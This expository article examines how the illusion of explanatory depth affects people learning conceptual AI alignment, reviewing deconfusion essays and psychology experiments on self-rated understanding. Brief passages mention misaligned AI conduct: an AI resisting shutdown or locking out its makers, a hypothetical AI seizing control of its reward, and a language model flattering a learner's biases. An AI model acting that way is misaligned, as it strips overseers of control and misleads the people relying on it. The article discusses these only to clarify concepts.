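# The illusion of explanatory depth in learning conceptual AI alignment

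## Agency, corrigibility and the work of deconfusion

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overestimate how well one understands how something works. Psychologists demonstrate it by asking people to rate their understanding, explain the thing step by step, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating tends to be lower. The illusion is a particular concern for people learning conceptual alignment research, the part of AI safety that relies more on argument, definition and mathematics than on experiment to work out what it would take for AI systems to pursue what people intend. Learners study concepts such as agency and corrigibility that experienced researchers still disagree about, and they seldom get an experimental result that could show them wrong.

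*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (Shimi, 2021) describes losing confidence in an argument that had seemed to make perfect sense ("It just clicked"). The doubts return, or a colleague points out a weak step, or people turn out to disagree about what the terms mean, so that the point is trivially right on one reading and trivially wrong on another. Afterwards the researcher knows little more than that the line of reasoning fails, and can't explain why clearly enough to pass it on. Shimi reports feeling this way "regularly", though this is one researcher's self-report. Still, in two of the three versions, other people reveal the flaw after the argument has seemed clear.

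Shimi came from theoretical computer science and missed it. Problems there were no easier, but mathematics gave a systematic way to check a solution and made it almost certain that the solution wouldn't be overturned later. Shimi warns that the tempting remedy of starting again with equations is also a trap, having once fallen into it with a definition of goal-directedness. The general hazard could be called false clarity, the feeling of understanding something you don't. It is broader than the illusion of explanatory depth, since a person can have it about a question that nobody has answered.

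### The notions themselves

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A school has the same kind of problem with its teachers if it pays them by test results to encourage learning and they drill students for the test instead.

Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, divides alignment research into applied work, which tests ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields such as reinforcement learning, and conceptual work, which clarifies the problems and looks for approaches to them. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, counts as conceptual only the research that neither experiments nor formal methods can check. This excludes a proof, which a mathematician can check line by line, but includes the question of whether its definitions capture the notion under debate.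 *Defining alignment research* argues that "alignment" primarily describes AIs, and that people apply it to research in a fairly confused way.

Agency is the property of acting to bring about some outcomes and not others. A person going out to buy milk has it, unlike falling rain. Researchers disagree about what else agency involves. Goal-directedness, the part of agency that researchers most often define formally, is the degree to which a system's behaviour or inner workings aim at a goal. A cat that finds the kitchen door shut and uses the window instead is more goal-directed than a wind-up toy that keeps walking into the door.

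A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it, change it or shut it down, and does not try to stop them. A trainee cook who stops when the chef says to, and does not start hiding mistakes to avoid being stopped again, is corrigible in this sense.

Anyone can tell the cat from the toy, but it is much harder to name the feature of the cat that makes the difference, or to say whether a chess program has it. A learner who sorts clear cases correctly may mistake that skill for a grasp of the concept, and hard cases that would reveal the mistake rarely come up in ordinary conversation.

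### Deconfusion

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on alignment theory, called the work of getting past this stage "deconfusion". In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained that this means making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares illustrates deconfusion with infinity. At ten, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. By twenty, Soares was no longer puzzled, having learned concepts that mathematicians worked hard to develop after 1700. One of these was Georg Cantor's method of comparing the sizes of two collections by pairing off their members. If eight objects are added to the counting numbers, the new objects can be paired with 1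 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Every member has a partner, so the larger collection is the same size as the original. Subtracting infinity from infinity, however, has no single answer. Removing all the counting numbers leaves nothing, while removing only those above 8 leaves eight numbers, although both remove infinitely many. Soares argues that deconfusion can be passed from person to person, so a student can think coherently about infinity without having to discover these concepts as Cantor did.

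Agency has no comparably settled theory to pass on. Soares admitted that explaining "optimization" or "aiming", two words central to the alignment problem, without talking nonsense would require care, and took that as a sign of remaining confusion. The same piece gives the example of programs such as Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which seem harmless partly because they reason about a chess or Go board and not about the real world. It is unclear what reasoning about the real world means. It cannot require that the true state of the universe be among the possibilities one considers, since ancient people reasoned perfectly well without knowing that physical equations existed. It might mean building internal models that are small representations of reality, but that doesn't explain why a hunter-gatherer's thoughts about a forest full of spirits count when a chessboard does not. Soares had no answer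 and suspected that the questions themselves were muddled.

Here too, trying to explain something is a test of understanding, much as in the psychologists' procedure, except that no correct answer exists to compare the explanation with. A person who explains badly may still understand a good deal, as Soares's own examples from the history of science show. Michael Faraday had an intuition for electromagnetism that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, until James Clerk Maxwell put it into a few lines of mathematics. Archimedes did useful work in calculus long before calculus was something one person could teach another. These cases don't show how often poor explainers understand their subject, because Faraday is remembered for an intuition that was right, and most people whose intuitions were equally strong but wrong have been forgotten.

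In June 2021, Shimi defined deconfusion more precisely as reducing a confused idea to ideas that people understand better, with an application in mind. The application can be anything, including curiosity, but there must be one, because the most useful version of the idea depends on it. Someone who wants a notion of goal-directedness to predict whether a system will resist shutdown needs a different one from someone who wants to describe animals. Shimi added that the proposal had not yet proved useful enough to count as the definition of the word. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page still gives both a narrow sense, a branch of alignment research, and a broad one that covers any topic.

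According to Shimi, confusion is rarely obvious to the person who has it. They have at most a nagging feeling, and anyone who can state the confusion clearly has already begun to resolve it. Shimi's examples include people who assert a thing one day and its opposite the next, have intuitions that cover only a small fraction of the cases, or argue about a concept without ever finding the point on which they differ. Another form is especially hard to notice when thinking alone. A person defends a bold claim against an objection by quietly retreating to a weaker meaning of the same words, then returns to the bold meaning once the objection has passed. To that person, this probably feels like having answered the objection.

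Shimi also distinguishes confusion from ordinary ignorance, such as that of a learner who has not read a good textbook that already exists. Beginners in conceptual alignment are both ignorant and confused, because they do not know the existing arguments and those arguments do not settle the matter. Reading removes the ignorance, and the relief this brings is easy to mistake for progress on the problem itself.

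### Who corrects the learner

A beginner in programming who misunderstands a loop finds out within seconds, when the program crashes or prints the wrong number. An experimental scientist waits longer for a result, but it can still differ from what everybody in the laboratory expected. In conceptual research, as Carlsmith describes it, people think, argue and reach a view, but never get to see the answer. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy and futurism, where widespread and stubborn disagreement suggests to Carlsmith that people have a fairly weak record of evaluating work. Researchers can now run experiments on some questions about deceptive AI that they could once only discuss, but this doesn't help a learner whose question still can't be tested.

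Correction therefore has to come from other people, so it matters what they can reliably judge. The most direct measurement uses written arguments. For *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 560 short texts that take a position on a topic in decision theory, philosophy or AI risk, along with 1,461 arguments against those positions, and had researchers rate the arguments. The raters used a detailed rubric that, according to the research group Epoch AI, has seven dimensions, including how central, strong and correct an objection is. For about 50 arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then discussed them, for seven or eight hours in all.

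In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), the raters' final scores after discussion were close to the group average, with errors of 0.044 to 0.065 on the paper's measure. GPT-5, the best model in that comparison, had an error of 0.153. A more telling result for a learner is that the raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was right.

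This suggests that a mentor can help by finding flaws in the learner's reasoning, even though nobody has a correct account of agency to teach. A mentor can point out that the second step does not follow from the first, or that "goal" has changed its meaning halfway down the page, and another competent mentor would probably agree. The evidence for this is indirect, because the raters were judging finished texts rather than a student's half-formed idea. There were also few raters, and one of them, Emery Cooper, had rated nearly every argument in the collection. Discussing an argument for hours before settling on a rating also brings ratings together, whoever is right. Experts who agree may also all be making the same mistake.

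A learner can also test an argument on a language model at any time. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August 2026 with a score of 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 91. The index combines the rated arguments with tests of logical consistency and decision theory, so the score is only a rough guide to how well the model would criticise a student's essay. Carlsmith also notes that a model's answer may play to the biases of the person asking. A learner who wants to hear that an idea is clear would find this hard to notice.

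### How the training works in 2026

In 2021, universities taught the programming and machine learning needed for applied alignment work, while conceptual work, Shimi wrote, depended on a few newcomers who had struggled with Alignment Forum posts long enough to understand them. Machine-learning conferences almost never accepted conceptual papers, so beginners could not count on even rough correction from anonymous reviewers.

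The route is more regular now. MATS, a nonprofit that pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors, had trained 446 fellows over four years by the time of *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, and in 2026 it moved to three fellowships a year. Its first autumn cohort, based mainly in Berkeley and London, had a ten-week programme from 28 September to 4 December, with a stipend of $5,000 a month. Most fellows do not work on concepts, but MATS has a theory track for problems in which finding the right formalization is part of the work. The track selects for mathematical maturity, though one stream, on when people can justifiably trust an AI system, rates applicants by philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. According to the stream's description, someone with plenty of mathematics and no philosophy might struggle to see which theorems are worth having.

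Supervision varies by mentor. The stream on trust offers each fellow an hour alone with the mentor every week and a two-hour group meeting, and expects fellows to settle on a topic by the second week. At the Alignment Research Center, which is looking for a mathematical account of how neural networks produce their behaviour, fellows get at least an hour a week, and two or three are not unusual. A mentor who studies how groups of agents interact comes in person about two days a week, talks with whoever is around, and asks for very clear and curious thinking but no formal qualifications. *Applying to MATS* describes two milestones for the summer programme. The first has in the past been a research plan, and the second is a poster that fellows present at a symposium. Fellows in the theory track are meant to finish with a paper, a conceptual write-up or a formal result, although MATS expects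 many of them to keep refining it afterwards.

For a fellow in the trust stream, this comes to about ten hours alone with the mentor over the whole programme and another twenty in a group, much more than Shimi's newcomers had in 2021. The fellow still spends most of the week without the mentor. An idea about corrigibility that was confusing on Monday may seem clear by Thursday, and the learner has to decide whether to build on it or keep questioning it. That decision depends on how good the feeling of being deconfused is as evidence of understanding. Psychologists have measured how far such feelings mislead people about everyday devices and natural processes, and alignment researchers have written down some of their own mistakes, but connecting the two takes an argument.

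## The experiments that found the illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), and most later experiments copy their procedure or a shortened form of it. They first taught participants to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding of items such as a crossbow, so that everyone had roughly the same idea of what a 1, a 4 and a 7 meant. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zippers and can openers.

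Participants wrote step-by-step causal explanations for four of those items. They had to state "how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain", an instruction that later researchers have reused almost word for word. An explanation of a zipper, for example, had to describe how pulling the slider locks the teeth together and why they stay locked, not just that it joins two strips of cloth. Participants then rated their understanding again.

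Next, participants answered a diagnostic question that they could answer properly only if they knew the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), who repeated the procedure for *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, asked how pulling the handle of a hand pump makes air enter the chamber. Participants rated their understanding a third time, then read a short expert explanation and gave two more ratings. The first was how well they now thought they had understood the item before reading the explanation, and the second was how well they understood it after reading it. The last rating is a useful check on the others, because someone who has just read how a lock works should feel better informed. If the ratings kept falling, one would suspect that participants were only getting tired of the questionnaire.

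People rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. In *Understanding, fast and shallow*, Gaviria and Corredor (2024) cite an estimated effect size from the second and third of the 2002 studies. Cohen's d was 0.49, meaning the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much ratings vary.

Rozenblit and Keil also repeated the test with facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and narratives such as the plots of films. Ratings fell much less for facts and plots, and not at all for procedures. Someone who believes they can cook pasta generally finds that they were right when they write out the steps. This contrast matters as much as the drop itself, because if people exaggerated everything they knew, their ratings would have fallen for every kind of knowledge.

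### Measuring the drop

Researchers measure the illusion for each item as a person's first rating minus the rating they give after writing an explanation, then average these scores over items and then over people. Some papers subtract the other way round, so a bigger illusion is a more negative number, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz use the rating after the diagnostic question instead of the one after the explanation. Results from different papers are therefore not always directly comparable.

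Suppose a student rates five devices, explains each of them and rates it again (the numbers are invented):

| Device | R1 | R2 | R1 − R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipper | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Can opener | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Piano key | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Flush toilet | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Car ignition | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The student's score is 0.8, and real results look similar. In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, Wilson and Marsh (2023) had 51 undergraduates at Lehigh University explain the same five devices, and the average rating fell by 0.69, from 4.23 to 3.54.

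Individual students varied a lot around that average. After explaining the zipper, 65% lowered their rating, 20% left it alone and 16% raised it. For the flush toilet, only 39% lowered it while 31% raised it, and the overall change was too small to distinguish from chance. So explaining something often makes people feel they know less, but a fair number feel they know more. Perhaps some of them had rated themselves cautiously and then found, while writing, that they could work out the explanation.

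The measure also doesn't check people's ratings against what they know. A person who knows nothing about locks and a locksmith who becomes less confident both score 1 if they go from 7 to 6. Someone who starts at 2 can fall by 1 at most, however little they know. The score therefore measures only how much people change their ratings, and showing that their first ratings were wrong requires separate evidence.

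### Children, and outside judges

Candice Mills and Frank Keil (2004) also found the illusion in children, and again it did not extend to every kind of knowledge. The effect is therefore unlikely to be limited to university students, who take part in many of these experiments. Researchers have since reported it in experts as well as novices, and for topics ranging from mental disorders to public policy.

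In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) report three preregistered studies from Germany with 607 participants in all. They mainly tested whether feeling powerful strengthens the illusion. In the first study, some participants imagined choosing a flatmate for a large apartment, which was meant to make them feel powerful, while others imagined urgently needing a room in an unattractive one. Power made very little difference across the three studies, but the illusion appeared in all of them.

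In the first study, 163 people, nearly all of them students, explained either three devices (a zipper, a sewing machine and a tachometer) or three procedures (tying a tie, driving from Bamberg to Nuremberg and cooking pasta). Their ratings of how well they understood the devices fell from 2.61 to 2.10 among those who felt powerful and from 2.53 to 2.33 among the rest. Ratings for the procedures showed no reliable change. In the second study, 202 people explained a zipper and a toilet, and their ratings fell from 3.38 to 3.13. In the third, with 242 people whose average age was 45, ratings fell from 4.22 to 3.82. All three studies found a drop, but a smaller one than at Lehigh.

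Körner and colleagues also trained five undergraduates to score the written explanations on the scale that participants had used to rate themselves. In the third study, participants first rated themselves at 4.22 on average, but the judges gave them an average of 2.92. By the judges' standard, these participants had overestimated themselves, and explaining closed less than a third of the gap. In the second study, however, the judges' scores (3.41 for one group and 3.54 for the other) were slightly higher than the participants' own first ratings. By that standard, the participants' first ratings were about right, and their ratings after explaining were too low.

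The judges' ratings deserve only limited weight, since the judges were students, not engineers, and their idea of a 3 may differ from a participant's. The second study also offered vouchers to the best performers, which may have improved participants' explanations. Even so, the two results together mean that a fall in someone's rating does not show that the earlier rating was too high.

### Rating the same thing twice

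R2 might be lower than R1 simply because it comes second. People may take being asked the same question again as a hint that their first answer was too generous. They also tend to rate themselves higher the first time they fill in a scale than they do later, even if nothing has happened in between. To learn how much of the drop comes from repeating the ratings, researchers need a comparison group that rates everything twice without explaining anything.

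*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) included a comparison group whose members copied out a description of a bedroom, about as long as a typical explanation, instead of explaining anything. Their ratings of their own understanding fell by 0.19 of a point in one experiment and 0.15 in another. Most earlier experiments with a comparison group had found no fall in that group. These falls are small, but not negligible next to drops of 0.25 or 0.40. Among people who did write an explanation, ratings for the thing they explained fell by 0.36 and 0.21, so explaining it accounts for a drop of only 0.17 in the first experiment and 0.06 in the second.

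Psychologists often call this problem regression to the mean, which is strictly something else. Any rating depends partly on chance. Someone who gave the zipper a 6 in a confident mood will probably give it a 5 the next day, and someone who gave it a 2 in a gloomy mood will probably rate it higher. On its own, this doesn't change the group's average, because the falls and rises cancel out. It becomes a serious problem only when researchers select the people or items with the highest first ratings, since those ratings will tend to fall.

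Wilson and Marsh use the term for the broader idea that people become more conservative when they rate something repeatedly. They argue that this can't fully explain the drop in ratings, because the size of the drop depended on the kind of explanation a person had written, and there is no reason repetition alone would produce that pattern. The procedures in Körner and colleagues' first study are further evidence. Participants rated those repeatedly too, and their ratings hardly fell, even though they started much higher and had plenty of room to fall.

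### What people take the question to mean

A person's second rating can also fall because they interpret the question differently, not because they have reassessed their knowledge. "How well do you understand a zipper?" might mean how well you know what a zipper is for and how to use one, and by that standard nearly everybody deserves a 7. After spending ten minutes trying to write out the causal steps, a person will take the question more strictly, to mean how well they can explain the mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to operate it.

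Rozenblit and Keil's training with the scale was one safeguard against this ambiguity, but Silk-Eglit and Kurtz thought it insufficient, because the instructions for the first rating still asked only how well people felt they understood each item. They gave 83 undergraduates either those instructions or new ones that asked specifically how the device physically worked. With the new wording, the drop in ratings disappeared for the hand pump and shrank for the zipper. The difference across both devices was about 0.6 of a standard deviation, large enough for them to conclude that much of the illusion came from the ambiguity. The students were split among four groups and explained only two devices, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the illusion would remain elsewhere.

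Meyers and colleagues addressed the objection in a similar way. Their first experiment left out the training and didn't tell people what a rating should cover. In the next two, they told everyone, before both ratings, to consider whether they could give an explanation from the first step to the last. Ratings still fell after people had tried to explain something, and by more than in the comparison group. The drop for the item they had explained was smaller than in the first experiment (0.36 and 0.21, against 0.39), which fits the idea that misreading the scale accounts for some of the effect. But the samples and items also differed, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the wording as Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's did.

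Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked half the students to list similar objects before explaining a device, and to write down how each resembled the device and differed from it. The researchers expected this to bring out the important parts and improve the explanations. The explanations stayed shallow, and students' ratings of how well they understood the zipper dropped more than without the comparison. Comparing may have made the gaps in their understanding easier to see. It may equally have made a hard task longer and left people feeling worse about themselves.

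### A specific gap or a general loss of confidence

The usual account of the illusion is that trying to explain something shows people a gap in their understanding. They think they know how a lock works, find they can't write down what the key does to the pins, and lower their rating of their own understanding. If this is right, the size of the drop should depend on how good their explanation is.

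The drop in ratings depended to some extent on how good the explanations were. Wilson and Marsh asked students how complete and how accurate their explanations had been. Students who thought they had left out more lowered their ratings more, by about 0.23 of a point for each ten percentage points of missing information. Students who felt they had missed big, important parts also lowered their ratings more, whereas missing small details made no difference. Two coders counted the causal links in each explanation, meaning places where one part acts on another, as when a user clamps down on the handles of a can opener. Fewer links went with a larger drop, but each link accounted for only about 0.06 of a point, and an average explanation had between four and five.

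The students judged completeness after lowering their ratings, so the lower rating might have made the explanation seem worse in retrospect, as Wilson and Marsh acknowledge. The coders' counts avoid this problem but show the weakest effect.

The students' beliefs about how accurate their explanations were did not predict the drop in their ratings. People lowered their ratings when they noticed that something was missing, but suspecting that something was wrong had no detectable effect. A false explanation with no noticeable gaps would probably leave its author's confidence intact. This is an inference, since Wilson and Marsh didn't score the explanations for accuracy, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to test their own ideas by explaining them.

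Evidence from items that people never tried to explain is harder to reconcile with the gap account. In the usual procedure, participants re-rate only what they have explained. Meyers and colleagues had people rate six items, explain one of them, and re-rate all six. The first experiment, with 240 people recruited online, used six devices, such as helicopters, sewing machines and quartz watches. The second added the comparison group, and the third mixed two devices with two natural phenomena (how snow forms and how earthquakes occur) and two political topics.

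| Experiment | What people re-rated | R1 | R2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The item they explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | The five they did not explain | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The item they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | The five they did not explain | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All six, after copying a text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | The item they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
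| 3 | The five they did not explain | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | All six, after copying a text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

People who had struggled to explain a piano key then thought they understood speedometers less well. How similar people judged the two devices to be made no difference. The effect was uneven, and people who explained the zipper did not lower their ratings of the quartz watch.

Ratings seem to fall further for the unexplained items than for the explained one, but Meyers and colleagues warn against reading the table that way, since ratings for some items fell more when people explained them and ratings for others fell more when people explained something else. The second and third experiments also call for caution because more people finished in the copying group than in the explaining group (172 against 156, then 145 against 119). Some participants may have given up when they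 found that they had to explain something, and those who stayed may have been more reflective and readier to revise their ratings.

Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, directly compared devices that participants had explained with devices they had not. In their preregistered experiment, 69 usable participants rated their understanding of twelve devices and explained six of them. Half the participants explained one set of six and half explained the other, so the result could not be due to one set being easier. Ratings fell for both kinds of device, but significantly more for the unexplained ones. How complete the explanations seemed and how many links they had again predicted the drop for explained devices, but not for unexplained ones.

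Wilson and Marsh suggest that failing at a task lowers people's confidence about similar ones. Their design would make this effect especially strong, because participants re-rated the unexplained devices last, after writing six explanations, many of them poor. The discomfort of failing to explain a freezer can therefore lower someone's rating for ballpoint pens, even if they haven't discovered a gap in their understanding of pens.

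In a doctoral thesis that builds on these experiments, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, Meyers (2024) proposes that a failed explanation has two effects. It makes people recognise gaps in their knowledge of the thing they tried to explain, and it temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. To test for the first effect, Meyers had ChatGPT score the explanations. People's ratings of their understanding dropped more when they had explained an item much less well than they thought they understood it, but only for the items they explained. This agrees with Wilson and Marsh's results, and the agreement is more convincing because the two studies judged explanations in different ways.

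The two-effects account is the best reading of the evidence so far, and it weakens the popular version of the finding without overturning it. People do seem to respond to particular gaps, but the second effect could account for most of what the procedure measures, and nobody can tell the two effects apart from one person's ratings. The written explanation is more informative than either rating because a reader can see which step is missing.

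The general loss of confidence may be reasonable, since a person who has badly overrated their grasp of zippers has probably overrated their grasp of locks as well. Meyers and colleagues think it could also be useful in teaching. A student who can't explain a concept in chemistry might, for a time, become more open to readings in philosophy. But when Meyers added everyday procedures to the list of items, participants' ratings did not fall at all, even for the kinds of things that had shown a drop before. Perhaps being able to do something familiar restored their confidence. It is also unclear how long the loss of confidence lasts. In 2024, Wilson and Marsh were planning to bring participants back after a week to find out.

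The thesis's results for narratives also differ from those of the 2002 studies. Meyers found a drop in ratings for the plots of familiar films, where Rozenblit and Keil had found only a small one. Meyers found no drop for procedures. Körner and colleagues' first study and the thesis's separate experiment on procedures both support the contrast between devices and procedures, but that contrast disappeared when Meyers put procedures in the same list as other items. The contrast between devices and stories now looks less secure, and so does the claim that the illusion is confined to knowledge of causes.

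### Overconfidence and the Dunning-Kruger effect

Overconfidence is the belief that one's knowledge, performance or prospects are better than they are. Researchers usually measure it by comparing people's self-ratings with a score. The illusion of explanatory depth is specific to explanations. Researchers usually measure it by comparing people's self-ratings with the ratings they give a few minutes later, so a person can show one without the other.

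In the best-known form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, named after the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, people who do worst on a test tend to overrate their performance the most. To show this, a researcher has to test people, sort them by score and compare their scores with their guesses. The illusion of explanatory depth can be shown without a test or sorting, and it doesn't imply that people who know least overestimate their understanding the most. Someone who understands engines well may still think they understand them better than they do.

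Sorting people by their test scores introduces regression to the mean. The lowest scorers include some who were unlucky that day, and their guesses about themselves reflect their usual ability, so they look overconfident even if they know themselves well. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on how scientists come to believe that they understand more than they do, attributes some of the Dunning-Kruger effect to regression to the mean and says the amount is debated. The essay also suggests that the illusion of explanatory depth may contribute to the effect. That seems plausible for tests that call for explanations, but less so for tests of, say, grammar.

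The clearest example of overconfidence without the illusion comes from Körner and colleagues' first study, in which some participants explained procedures such as driving from Bamberg to Nuremberg. Among them, those who had imagined choosing a flatmate rated their understanding at 4.43 before explaining and 4.22 afterwards, which was not a reliable drop. The judges gave them 3.88, so they had overrated themselves, and writing out the procedure did little to make them notice.

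## Where the feeling of understanding comes from

People usually judge how well they understand something within seconds, too quickly to check what they could explain. They go by how familiar it is and how easily it comes to mind, which are poor guides to how much detail they know. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reviews earlier work in which fewer than half the people who looked at fifteen drawings of a US penny could pick out the accurate one. Most people, including many experts, could not draw a bicycle with its pedals, chain and frame in the right places. Someone learning conceptual alignment can get the same feeling of ease from knowing what a thing is supposed to do, having a familiar word or a fluent account of it, or having someone at hand who seems to understand it.

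### What a thing does and how it works

A functional explanation describes what something is for or what it does, while a mechanistic explanation describes the parts or steps that produce the result. "A stapler fastens sheets of paper" is functional. A mechanistic explanation has to mention the spring that pushes the staples forward, the blade that drives one through the paper and the plate that bends its legs. In ordinary speech, knowing either explanation counts as understanding a stapler.

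Silk-Eglit and Kurtz blamed this double meaning for much of the illusion. Jeffrey Zemla and Daniel Corral, the psychologists who ran the 2024 framing study, tested the idea without asking anyone for an explanation. They had 329 undergraduates rate how well they understood 41 devices on a seven-point scale. Everyone answered the same question, but half saw a photograph of each device whole and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for those with exposed parts. Exposing the parts lowered the ratings for every device except the spray bottle, whose ratings were almost the same either way.

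The photographs may have lowered people's ratings by revealing gaps in their knowledge, as well as by changing how they interpreted the question. Someone who sees six unfamiliar pieces of a stapler learns that they know less about staplers than they thought, so it makes sense for them to lower their rating. In a second experiment, with 381 undergraduates, the researchers therefore replaced the pictures next to each device with a true-or-false statement that was unrelated to the device. One group judged functional statements, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Another judged mechanistic statements, such as the false claim that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. A third group saw no statements.

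People who had judged mechanistic statements rated their understanding of the devices at 4.84, against 5.10 for the functional group and 5.11 for those with no statements. The similarity of the last two figures fits the idea that people think of function by default, though finding no difference is weak evidence. The mechanistic statements also had a much smaller effect than the photographs. They were harder than the functional ones, and a run of hard questions may simply lower people's confidence, much as a failed explanation seems to. But devices whose ratings fell most with the photographs also tended to have larger drops with the mechanistic statements (a correlation of 0.32), which a general loss of confidence wouldn't predict.

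Earlier, in 2010, Zemla, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer asked some people how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others how well they understood how its parts enable it to work. People asked about the parts gave lower first ratings, and their ratings dropped less after they gave an explanation. In another experiment, the researchers had people write about either why or how they do things such as getting dressed or backing up a computer. Writing about why was meant to make them think abstractly. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites this work for the claim that abstract thinking makes the illusion more common.

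If thinking about purposes leads people to rate the wrong kind of understanding, it should have raised their first ratings in that second experiment, but it did not. Zemla and Corral offer two reasons. Describing how you drive a car is describing a procedure, which has little to do with how the engine works. The participants had also already read a detailed mechanistic account of a pen, so they may have known what kind of understanding the scale measured. Rozenblit and Keil originally found the illusion for tides and earthquakes too, which have no purpose. It was slightly smaller there than for devices, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Mistaking function for mechanism therefore probably explains part of the illusion but leaves much of it unexplained.

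"A corrigible AI accepts correction" is a functional explanation, and so is any longer definition that lists what the AI lets its operators do. A learner who has absorbed one can object when a film robot locks its makers out, and can explain to a friend why corrigibility would be good to have. The learner can do both without any idea of what would have to happen inside an AI for it to let an operator switch it off when it can see that this would leave its task unfinished. Similarly, someone can know that a lock keeps a door shut without knowing how the lock works.

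Someone who doesn't know how a lock works can at least unscrew the plate and look. Zemla and Corral mention the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device, as a rare case where the parts are better known than the purpose. Archaeologists have its gears but have long argued over exactly what they were for. With corrigibility, researchers agree fairly well on the purpose but not on how it would work. A learner who rates their understanding of it 6 out of 7 may be honestly reporting how well they understand its purpose.

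Noticing the switch from one kind of understanding to the other takes some effort, so tired or distracted people might miss it more often. Gaviria and Corredor tested this with college students, who rated their understanding of eight events in Colombian history, including the founding of the FARC guerrilla movement. For each rating, some students had two seconds to memorise an irregular pattern of four boxes and a pair of nonsense syllables, then four seconds to answer. Others memorised an easy pattern and took as long as they liked. Each student then explained one event and rated their understanding of it again.

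Ratings fell by about one point on average. They fell about a third of a point more among the students with the heavier load, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the experiment did not confirm the prediction. In a further, exploratory analysis, ratings in both groups fell more among students who did worse on the memory tasks. The drop was also smaller for students with higher scores on a short test of reflective thinking. A typical question on such a test is what crackers cost if soup and crackers together cost $4.50 and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. (Most people want to answer 50 cents, but the answer is 25.) In Zemla and Corral's work, the same kind of test predicted lower ratings of understanding in the experiment with photographs but not in the one with statements.

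These patterns are suggestive at best, because a student who wasn't paying much attention could do badly on the memory tasks and also give careless ratings, even if memory and ratings are otherwise unrelated. If the patterns are real, though, the end of an evening spent reading forum posts is a bad time to judge whether one has understood corrigibility.

It is also unclear how well training protects against the illusion. Students who had taken courses in Colombian history showed a drop about half a point smaller than the rest. But Gaviria and Corredor also cite Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil, who found that graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own degree, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as WiFi. A fellow with a computer science degree might be better than a philosopher at spotting a gap in an account of an algorithm, but worse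 at noticing that they can't say what "optimization" means.

### Names and smooth explanations

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized the names that AI researchers gave to parts of their programs. Programmers who call the main loop UNDERSTAND have assumed what the program was supposed to achieve, and may mislead themselves and many others. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether what it did could persuade anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

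In 2024, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that people in the field had read warnings of this kind and made the same mistake anyway. The words Turner considers suspect include "agent", "goal", "optimizer", "reward" and "power-seeking". Each implies wanting or intending in everyday use, and readers import that meaning without any argument for it. Turner also found it odd that people say they worry about goal-directed optimizers, admit that they aren't sure what those are, and conclude that they should work on deconfusion. On this view, the name itself created the feeling that there was a definite thing to be confused about.

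The word "reward" is the clearest case. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and a number called the reward determines how strongly training reinforces each one. A learner might reason that the AI gets rewards for pleasing its users, that creatures want rewards, and that a clever enough AI will therefore try to seize control of its own reward. If the learner replaces "reward" with "the number that set the strength of each update", the middle step disappears. The number doesn't imply that the finished system wants it, just as a beetle's fitness score in biology doesn't imply that the beetle wants a high one. The conclusion might still be right, but it now needs an argument about what training tends to produce. One participant in the discussion that followed maintained that a well-known version of the argument still works after this substitution, while Turner thought it depended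 on the word.

Others replied that the words do little harm to people who use them for a living, because the everyday associations of a word like "reward" fall away after enough technical work with it. One commenter pointed out that when a statistician says "expectation", meaning an average weighted by probabilities, nobody thinks the statistician is describing a feeling of anticipation. On this view, it would be fairer to wait until a word leads someone to reason badly and then object to the reasoning. Even people who accepted that the terms mislead firmly disagreed with Turner's broader claim that much of the case for accident risk from advanced AI comes down to word games.

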